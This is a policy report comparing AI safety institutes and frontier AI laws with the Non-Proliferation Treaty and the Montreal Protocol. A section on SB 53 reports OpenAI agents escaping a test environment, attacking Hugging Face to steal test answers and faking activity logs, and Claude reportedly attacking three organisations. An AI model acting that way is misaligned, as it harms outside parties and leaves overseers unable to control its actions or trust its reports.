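Britain's institute stayed mostly the same after it was renamed, and until June 2026 it was reasonable to think the same of CAISI, its American counterpart. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed CAISI's first renaming because the centre would keep evaluating models, and said the remaining challenge was to give it enough resources and authority. The agreements of May 2026 seemed to support this view. Since June, the centre has continued its technical work but lost much of its public role and probably some of its independence. The evidence on independence is weaker because it comes from anonymous officials, whereas anyone can check which reports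 the centre has published.

Both governments replaced the word "safety" in the same year, yet one institute can publish a test of an unreleased American model within a week and the other apparently cannot. The new names explain little of this difference, which comes from what each government did afterwards.

Both institutes still exist, so they pass the test of legal force in a limited sense, but no law protects either. On content, AISI has kept its main task of testing models and informing the public, while the American centre has kept only part of that task. The compliance test is harder to apply because companies have no legal duty to cooperate. More of them now cooperate, however, and the American centre has agreements with five developers, up from two.

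The effect on risk depends on whether anyone acts on the findings. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2025 that government testers in both countries had found previously unknown flaws, and that the work was helping make their models harder to misuse. But an institute that finds a more serious danger cannot stop a release. When the US government wanted Anthropic's models off the market, it had to use export-control law.

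Institutes are less likely to become outdated than a fixed compute threshold, because testers can write harder tests as models improve without waiting for a change in the law. They are much less protected against reversal, since the government that pays for the tests can also decide who sees the results.

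## Have AI rules written into law held up better?

The safety institutes rely on companies' cooperation, but four laws now place binding duties on developers of the most advanced models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four have survived so far, although President Trump and some members of Congress have tried to override the state laws. One reason may be that legislators removed the toughest duties from the California and New York laws before they took effect. The laws are also very new. Two do not apply until January 2027, and no major developer appears to have paid a fine under any of the four.

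### What the laws require

| Law | Start | Main duties of the largest developers | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
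| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents, plus registration | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | Similar to the other states | Similar to the other states |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, apart from the Illinois audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the audits start in 2028.

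The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer's framework to describe in detail how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law addresses catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

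From January, large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement falls well short of a safety licence. But developers must also pay the running costs of the office that oversees them, which gives it a steadier income than the American testing centre has. In November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

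European fines could be far larger than American ones. A company with yearly sales of $10 billion could be fined 3% of that in Europe, or $300 million, but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that the California and New York laws give no one.

### How company promises became legal duties

In the RAISE Act, New York's legislators acknowledge that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but object that some were not giving the public enough information. A California State Senate press release says SB 53 writes companies' voluntary commitments into law so that all companies are on an equal footing. In Europe, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following a code of practice that includes writing a safety framework.

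Turning the practice into law exposed large developers to penalties. A company that ignored its own voluntary framework risked only bad publicity. Under the RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The state laws, however, do not set a minimum level of safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, explains that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it from doing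 so.

Developers are legally required to have a framework, but they can still choose most of what it promises. This gives them an awkward incentive to make vague promises, since specific ones give the attorney general something to enforce. New York's requirement to describe procedures "in detail" may help a little, but someone will have to decide how much detail is enough.

### What legislators gave up

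California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much tougher. It would have required frontier companies to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths, have outsiders audit them every year and maintain a way to shut their models down, according to the local news site Mission Local. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The next year its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned with SB 53, which relied mainly on transparency.

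According to the committee analysis, legislators then narrowed SB 53 as well in response to opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer, so California now needs a new statute to change its compute threshold. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

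New York weakened its law more, and later. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes two important provisions that the amended law dropped: a required yearly independent audit and a ban on large developers deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." The maximum penalties also fell by 90%, from the $10 million and $30 million that Mondaq found in the original text.

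The amendment repealed and replaced the original text before any developer had to comply. That fits the definition of a reversal, although Hochul had agreed the main changes with legislators before she signed the first version. In December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited a person familiar with the talks who said that her version had also dropped the duty to report security incidents, but the final law kept a reporting duty.

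In July 2026, Illinois adopted compulsory audits, which both of the larger states had given up. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so the Illinois rule could affect what developers do everywhere. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation.

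### A hack that California did not have to hear about

The first serious test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026. During an internal test in June and July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision, exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. Mission Local describes the attack as an effort to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

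On 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the hack, which OpenAI disclosed publicly, "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The reason appears to be the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. According to the committee analysis, legislators had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, so an earlier draft might have covered the hack. A lower compute threshold would probably not have helped, because the incident would still have needed to meet the definition.

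Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered it. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, members of Congress who had opposed that bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

There is a good case for starting with a light law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for beginning with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues likewise see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. But even on this view, the hack exposed a serious defect, because the state needed exactly this kind of evidence and had no right to receive it.

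It is also hard to tell how well companies are obeying the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

### Europe prepares its first cases

The European Commission is looking at the same hack, and at Anthropic's separate disclosure that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called these requests the first test of the rules.

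Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers.

Any case will depend heavily on how far the AI Act's exemption for research extends, because both incidents took place during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the law's reach. If they are right, the Commission could do little about models that cause harm before their release.

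The EU has meanwhile delayed other parts of the AI Act. A simplification package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 moves the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The package did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act aimed at frontier developers, and the AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026 as planned. Still, the delay showed that the EU was willing to change a deadline already written into law.

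### Washington against the state laws

In the United States, Congress can override state laws with a federal law, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then bypassed Congress and tried to discourage states from regulating AI. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he threatened them with Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois enacted its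 law in July.

The order has therefore failed to stop the main frontier laws, but KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may still challenge some state AI laws. New York and California can both accept incident reports made under federal rules if those rules are at least as strict as their own, but KPMG considers it unclear whether this would protect their laws.

A federal statute would be a much greater threat to state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A leading House Democrat soon undercut it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

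Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, circulated its own federal bill that autumn. After Politico published the confidential text in October, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. A national law could still improve on the state laws because it would apply in every state, but much would depend on whether it kept duties such as the Illinois audits.

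Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* expects hearings and subpoenas. These could produce results quickly, because committees with subpoena power can demand the key records about the hack that members of Congress had requested from OpenAI with little success. New legislation will be harder because Trump could veto it, though Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong AI laws much more likely than before.

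The most plausible deal would give Democrats national safety duties and Republicans some pre-emption of state law. Depending on its terms, the statute could extend the Illinois audits to the whole country or abolish them before the first one is done. If the parties cannot agree, the state laws will stay in place, and the states will be free to tighten them.

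## How well has the Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted?

The NPT has been in force for 56 years, and only North Korea has left it. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than American officials feared in the 1960s. The treaty's record on disarmament is much weaker, and in May 2026 the third review conference in a row failed to agree on a joint statement. It is unclear how much credit the treaty deserves for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union were already pressing many of the same countries not to build them. The AI laws are too new for anyone to judge how well they will last.

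### What the members promised

The main promises take up only a few short articles, and the text leaves a lot unsettled.

| Article | Promise | Not settled in the text |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | The five nuclear-weapon states give nobody the bomb, and the other members do not acquire it | How close to a bomb a member may come |
| III | Non-nuclear members accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material | How inspectors work, and exactly which exports need safeguards |
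| IV | Members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes | Whether that includes making fuel that could also go into a bomb |
| VI | Every member negotiates in good faith towards disarmament | A deadline |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice, and after 25 years the members decide how long to extend the treaty | A penalty for leaving |

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Each non-nuclear member negotiates its own agreement with the agency. Article III also forbids members to sell a non-nuclear state nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, unless the material will be under safeguards. The treaty text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs does not list this equipment.

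Article IV is the hardest part of the treaty to reconcile with the rest. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, so a country can build most of what it needs for a weapon while obeying the treaty. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, describes members coming "a screw's turn" from a weapon without breaking their obligations.

The treaty's terms were unequal from the start. Non-nuclear members had to forgo nuclear weapons as soon as they joined, while the five nuclear powers promised only to negotiate on disarmament.

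### Why the treaty came with a 25-year term

Neither the first American draft, in 1965, nor the Soviet draft of 1967 had an end date. Onderco explains in *Networked Nonproliferation* that America's European allies insisted on adding one. A West German official worried that German industry would fall behind in modern technology. Neutral Switzerland thought a permanent commitment hardly conceivable in a field developing so quickly and unpredictably. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to putting future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst.

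Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for states that gave six months' notice that they were leaving. The Soviet Union rejected this because it made leaving too easy. West Germany preferred a term of five to ten years, but the negotiators settled on 25, perhaps because the nuclear age was barely that old.

### How the members made it permanent

By the time the extension conference opened in New York in April 1995, the European allies had dropped their objections. Onderco argues that they did so partly because the United States had compensated them with conventional military help and nuclear protection, and partly because nuclear weapons had come to seem undesirable in countries such as Germany.

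Most of the remaining opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries. They feared that a permanent treaty would let the five powers keep their arsenals forever without any accountability, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. A treaty that could expire gave them some leverage. Alternatives included extending the treaty for a series of fixed periods, with a vote at the end of each, and extending it only on certain conditions.

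Supporters of a permanent treaty offered these countries several things. Indonesia and South Africa proposed combining the extension with tougher reviews and a set of principles and objectives for disarmament, and the conference adopted both. According to the Acronym Institute, the five nuclear powers had already made declarations about not using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, and the UN Security Council noted these in a resolution shortly before the conference. The Arab states got a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says they give this as their reason for accepting the extension.

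On 11 May, 174 of the 178 members approved the package without a vote. Rauf and Johnson describe its parts as "interlinked but not conditional". The extension was legally final, so the treaty would remain permanent even if the nuclear powers failed to keep the political promises that accompanied it.

The voting rule helps explain why the opponents settled for this. Article X required only a majority of the members, which was 90, and no national parliament had to ratify the result. Canada had submitted a draft for indefinite extension on behalf of 103 members, and eight more later sponsored it (United Nations, 1995), so its supporters already had enough votes to win. Opponents could bargain over the terms but had little hope of stopping the extension. If it had needed an amendment, any one of the five nuclear powers could have blocked it.

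The 1995 conference also came at a good time. South Africa had dismantled a secret arsenal and joined in 1991, while Argentina and Brazil had ended their suspected weapons programmes. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. France and China, which had stayed out for more than twenty years, joined in 1992. The United States also lobbied very hard, and one reviewer in an H-Diplo roundtable (2024) considers the conference an especially clear case of American coercion.

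### Changing the rules without changing the treaty

Governments have never amended the NPT. Instead, they have changed the inspections and export lists set outside the treaty, usually after a failure exposed a weakness.

In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Exporting countries responded with a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The list settled in practice what Article III meant by specially designed equipment. Several exporting countries also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Its members completely revised their policies and control lists in the 1990s, which Scheinman (2021) counts among that decade's major successes.

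The other big failure was in Iraq, an NPT member under IAEA safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme there. IAEA inspectors had missed it because they were checking the material and sites that Iraq declared, and Iraq had not declared this work.

From 1997 the IAEA therefore encouraged members to accept an Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as accurate. A state that accepts it must declare certain nuclear facilities and open them to inspection even if they hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can also take environmental samples more widely, to look for traces of nuclear material where there should be none.

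Ordinary inspections also spread slowly. Members are supposed to have a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months of starting negotiations. According to *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow, 2014), only 55% of members had one in 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect. By 2010 the figure was 87%. Some of these agreements included a "small quantities protocol", which excused states that said they had little nuclear material from most inspections. The IAEA had no means of checking that these states qualified. It introduced a stricter version in 2005, but only for states that accepted it.

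Changing the rules this way avoids the treaty's almost impossible amendment procedure, but a state can refuse the additions. About 140 states have the Additional Protocol in force, according to Robichaud, which leaves roughly 50 members without it. This is less of a problem for the export lists, because a seller can refuse to sell whether or not the buyer agrees.

### North Korea leaves, and Iran stays for now

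On the test of legal force the NPT does extremely well. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

North Korea first announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, after the IAEA caught it hiding work on plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal in June, just before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, it completed its withdrawal, as Ford recounts. North Korea argued that it had already served nearly all of its notice ten years earlier and didn't have to give any more. That February, the IAEA's board declared it in further non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. But years later, the treaty's other members had still issued no statement on the withdrawal, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). North Korea tested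 its first bomb in 2006.

Compliance has been good but not perfect. Leaving aside the five permitted powers, Kaplow counts 16 states that had an active weapons programme at some point between 1968 and the early 2010s. Nine of them were NPT members for at least part of that time. All nine except North Korea failed or gave up, including Iraq, Libya and Syria. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* concludes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is true, but North Korea made much of its progress while still a member.

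Iran is the hardest current case. The IAEA's board has found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States accuses it of refusing access to inspectors and stockpiling uranium enriched beyond any civilian need. Iran objects that the United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, have attacked nuclear sites that were under safeguards. The most recent war began on 28 February 2026, the second in less than eight months by Iran's count.

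Other governments could conclude from this that a member suspected of cheating may suffer severely. Or they could draw the opposite lesson, that safeguards offer no protection against attack and that a country which tells inspectors where its nuclear sites are may be helping its enemies find them. The treaty survived an earlier attack, Israel's 1981 bombing of a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. But the second lesson would be much harder to dismiss if Iran left the treaty, as some of its politicians want.

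### The neglected promise of disarmament

The treaty's record on the test of content is mixed. The ban on acquiring weapons and the duty to accept safeguards are as strict as they were in 1970. Article VI is also unchanged, but the nuclear powers have never negotiated the general disarmament it describes. The United States and the Soviet Union had a combined 57,000 warheads when the Cold War ended. The world total is now about 12,000, but the cuts have stopped. The last US–Russian arms control treaty expired in February, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Kimball (2026) argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of the five nuclear powers can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

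The members meet about every five years to review the treaty. These conferences work by consensus, unlike the 1995 decision to extend the treaty, so a single government can prevent agreement. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document because of a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an idea that went back to the 1995 bargain with the Arab states. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

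The 2026 conference broke down mainly over Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the final draft contained the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." According to diplomats who spoke to them anonymously, the United States insisted on keeping these words. Iran refused to accept them and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document to the members.

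The American delegation then suggested adopting only the paragraphs on improving future reviews. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well. China argued that governments could not pick out one part of a package.

The document would have achieved little even if the members had agreed on Iran. Viet had cut it from 13 pages to eight to seek a compromise. The cuts included a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The draft no longer called for urgent disarmament or criticised the expansion of arsenals, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It still supported the treaty banning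 nuclear tests, although the United States had tried to remove this.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the members' legal obligations remain the same, and conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 had also ended without agreement. But three failures in a row are new, and the next review is not until 2031. The members also cannot simply blame a bad international climate. Chatham House notes that they reached consensus in 1985 because Washington and Moscow chose to cooperate on it, even though nuclear arsenals were near their peak and Israel had recently bombed the Iraqi reactor.

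### Fewer nuclear powers than anyone expected

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was relying on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel.

Four of the eight built a bomb, and none was a member of the NPT at the time. China first tested one in 1964, before the treaty existed. The other four (Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany) joined the treaty and never built one. Since India's test in 1974, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa gave them up.

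At least two things other than the treaty could explain this apparent success. Countries that wanted a bomb may have stayed out, and those that joined may have already lost interest in one. Three of the four that joined without building one were also American allies, so they had another source of protection. Kennedy's forecast may also have been too gloomy, since forecasters of the time often assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so.

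### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Political scientists have tried to measure the treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. Of 13 statistical studies summarised in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The comparison is difficult mainly because governments choose whether to join. Some never wanted a bomb, so they gave up nothing by signing. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, then found that inspections made a secret programme too risky. In a third group, leaders with nuclear ambitions inherited the treaty from their predecessors and could not leave it without alarming other countries. The treaty restrained only the last two groups, but all three look the same in the data.

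The best-known attempt to solve this problem is Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which treats each country in each year as a separate observation. Fuhrmann and Lupu first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, based on its observable characteristics. They then matched members with non-members that had a similar likelihood of ratifying and were similar in other respects, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated probability of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

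Matching can only account for what researchers can measure. Governments that want a bomb try to hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have very different intentions. If the more determined ones tended to stay out of the treaty, the study exaggerates its effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. It is therefore unlikely that the treaty had no effect, but the sixfold estimate is probably too high.

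Jeffrey Kaplow avoids some of this problem by asking why members obey the treaty. In his book *Signing Away the Bomb*, he argues that each member is willing to go without nuclear weapons as long as others do. Governments can't be certain what others are doing in secret, so they judge by the treaty's recent record. The book's chapter *Compliance* (Kaplow 2022) supports this with statistical tests and the history of Japan's nuclear decisions.

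An earlier version of the tests, in Kaplow's 2014 paper, used data on every member except the five nuclear powers from 1968 to 2010. For each year he recorded whether a country had a weapons programme and how the number of violators had changed over the previous three years. In his simplest model, a logistic regression, one additional violator over those three years was associated with about double the odds that a given member had a weapons programme (the coefficient was 0.697, and e^0.697 ≈ 2). The result was similar after he allowed for wealth, recent wars, armed rivals and other influences.

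Members were also less likely to pursue weapons when a larger share of them had full safeguards agreements, which allow inspections. When very few did, the treaty's record of compliance made no significant difference, presumably because governments can learn little from an absence of known cheating if nobody is looking for it. Kaplow takes this as evidence that the treaty restrains its members, since inspections should not matter otherwise. But with only nine violators in more than forty years, a few unusual cases could strongly influence the results.

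The main rival explanation gives most of the credit to the superpowers. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) describe the treaty as the product of collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else and together had the power to enforce this. Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) argues that the United States worked for decades to stop friends and enemies alike from acquiring nuclear weapons, and that the NPT was one of many tools it used, along with alliances, arms sales, sanctions and threats of force. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* adds that such pressure was already limiting proliferation before the treaty existed, as were the cost and difficulty of making nuclear material.

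Japan fits this account well. After China's 1964 nuclear test, several secret Japanese commissions studied whether to build nuclear weapons. Japanese officials warned the United States that more tests by India or other countries could push Japan towards building its own bomb. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976 after deciding it was better off under American nuclear protection.

The statistics give less support to the idea that security guarantees were the main reason countries did not build nuclear weapons. In Kaplow's data, treaty members with a defence pact with a nuclear power were more likely to have a weapons programme. Great powers tend to protect countries that face serious threats, and those countries are also the most tempted to build a bomb, so the correlation does not show that guarantees backfire. The same selection problem makes the treaty's own effect hard to measure. Kaplow (2022),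 in *Membership*, also finds that American pressure poorly explains when countries joined the treaty, and that they were more likely to join when it seemed to be working.

The two explanations are compatible. American and Soviet pressure probably decided several of the most important cases, especially among allies, but the treaty made that pressure easier to apply. Inspections gave early warning, and a broken promise justified sanctions better than a superpower's displeasure did. The treaty also reassured countries that their neighbours had made the same promise, which mattered most for the many states that no superpower was watching closely.

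If Gavin is right, the greatest danger to the treaty is that allies stop trusting American protection, and failed review conferences are a distraction. If Kaplow is right, a general belief that the treaty is failing could lead countries to build weapons, a risk that the final chapter of his book, *Conclusion* (2022), raises directly. This could happen faster now than in the 1970s. Another chapter, *Latency* (2022), finds that membership has increased countries' underlying ability to make a bomb by helping them obtain civilian nuclear technology. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some of this ability as a hedge.

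## How did the Montreal Protocol keep up with new science and new chemicals?

The original Montreal Protocol would not have saved the ozone layer. In 1987, governments agreed only to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and freeze their use of three halons, which are used to put out fires. But the protocol, unlike the NPT, has a workable procedure for tightening its limits, and governments have used it many times. They have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. They were slower to deal with new chemicals that harm the climate but not the ozone layer. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China also secretly made a CFC that had been banned worldwide.

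### From a 50% cut to a ban

Scientists first warned in the early 1970s that CFCs might damage the ozone layer. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in it over Antarctica, but when negotiators met in Montreal two years later, nobody had proved what caused the hole.

The first limits were cautious. As adopted in 1987, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required developed countries to cut CFC consumption to half its 1986 level by the late 1990s. Governments could cancel the last step of that cut by a two-thirds vote, if the majority also accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

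Within months, aircraft measurements over Antarctica showed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone. Governments then quickly tightened the rules through adjustments for chemicals already on the list and amendments that mostly added new ones. The dates in this table are for developed countries.

| Year and place | Adjustments | Amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, London | End CFCs and halons by 2000 | Add ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; create the Multilateral Fund |
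| 1992, Copenhagen | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 | Add methyl bromide and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) |
| 1997, Montreal | Tighten existing schedules | Require licences for imports and exports |
| 1999, Beijing | Tighten existing schedules | Add bromochloromethane and further HCFC controls |
| 2007, Montreal | Bring the end of HCFCs forward by ten years | None |
| 2016, Kigali | None | Add the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) |

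### Weighting chemicals by the damage they do

Some chemicals destroy far more ozone per tonne than others. The protocol therefore gives each one an ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which compares the ozone it can destroy with what the same mass of CFC-11 can destroy. Multiplying a chemical's mass by its ODP gives a weighted amount, so a tonne of halon-1301, which has an ODP of 10, counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

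| 1,000 tonnes of | ODP | Weighted tonnes | CO₂ with the same warming effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12, the old standard refrigerant | 1.0 | 1,000 | 10.9 million tonnes |
| HCFC-22, a common replacement | 0.055 | 55 | 1.8 million tonnes |
| HFC-134a, a later replacement | 0 | 0 | 1.4 million tonnes |

The limits apply to the weighted total for a group of similar chemicals, so each country can choose which ones to cut first. Suppose a country used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, a cleaning solvent with an ODP of 0.8. Its weighted total would be 14,000 tonnes, and a 50% cut would lower it to 7,000. The country could stop using CFC-113, which would save 4,000 weighted tonnes, and save the other 3,000 by using less CFC-12. A country with cheap alternatives for refrigerators but not for solvents could cut CFC-12 first.

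Governments control consumption as well as production. They define consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so they can calculate it from factory and customs records without counting every refrigerator.

The last column of the table shows the effect on the climate, which the weighting leaves out. A company that replaced CFC-12 with HFC-134a eliminated its effect on the ozone layer and most of its effect on the climate. But 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a, which count as zero on the protocol's original scale, still warm the planet as much as 1.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

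### How an adjustment works

Any party can propose an adjustment, at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The proposal must build on the latest expert assessments. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. An adopted adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the UN has notified them. A government that can't accept an adjustment has to leave the protocol, which takes a year's notice.

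In practice the parties have always reached consensus. In July 2026 a dispute over committee seats seemed likely to force a vote, which would have been the first in the protocol's history, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The possibility of a vote probably still matters, because a government that knows it could be outvoted has more reason to compromise.

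An adjustment can be tiny. Governments limited each developed country's HCFCs in 1992 to a total based on its consumption in 1989:

limit = HCFC consumption + 3.1% of CFC consumption

Three years later, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the share of 1989 CFC consumption used to calculate a country's HCFC limit from 3.1% to 2.8%, and no parliament had to approve the change. A country that had consumed 2,000 tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989 saw its limit drop from 5,100 tonnes to 4,800, with all amounts weighted by ozone depletion potential (ODP).

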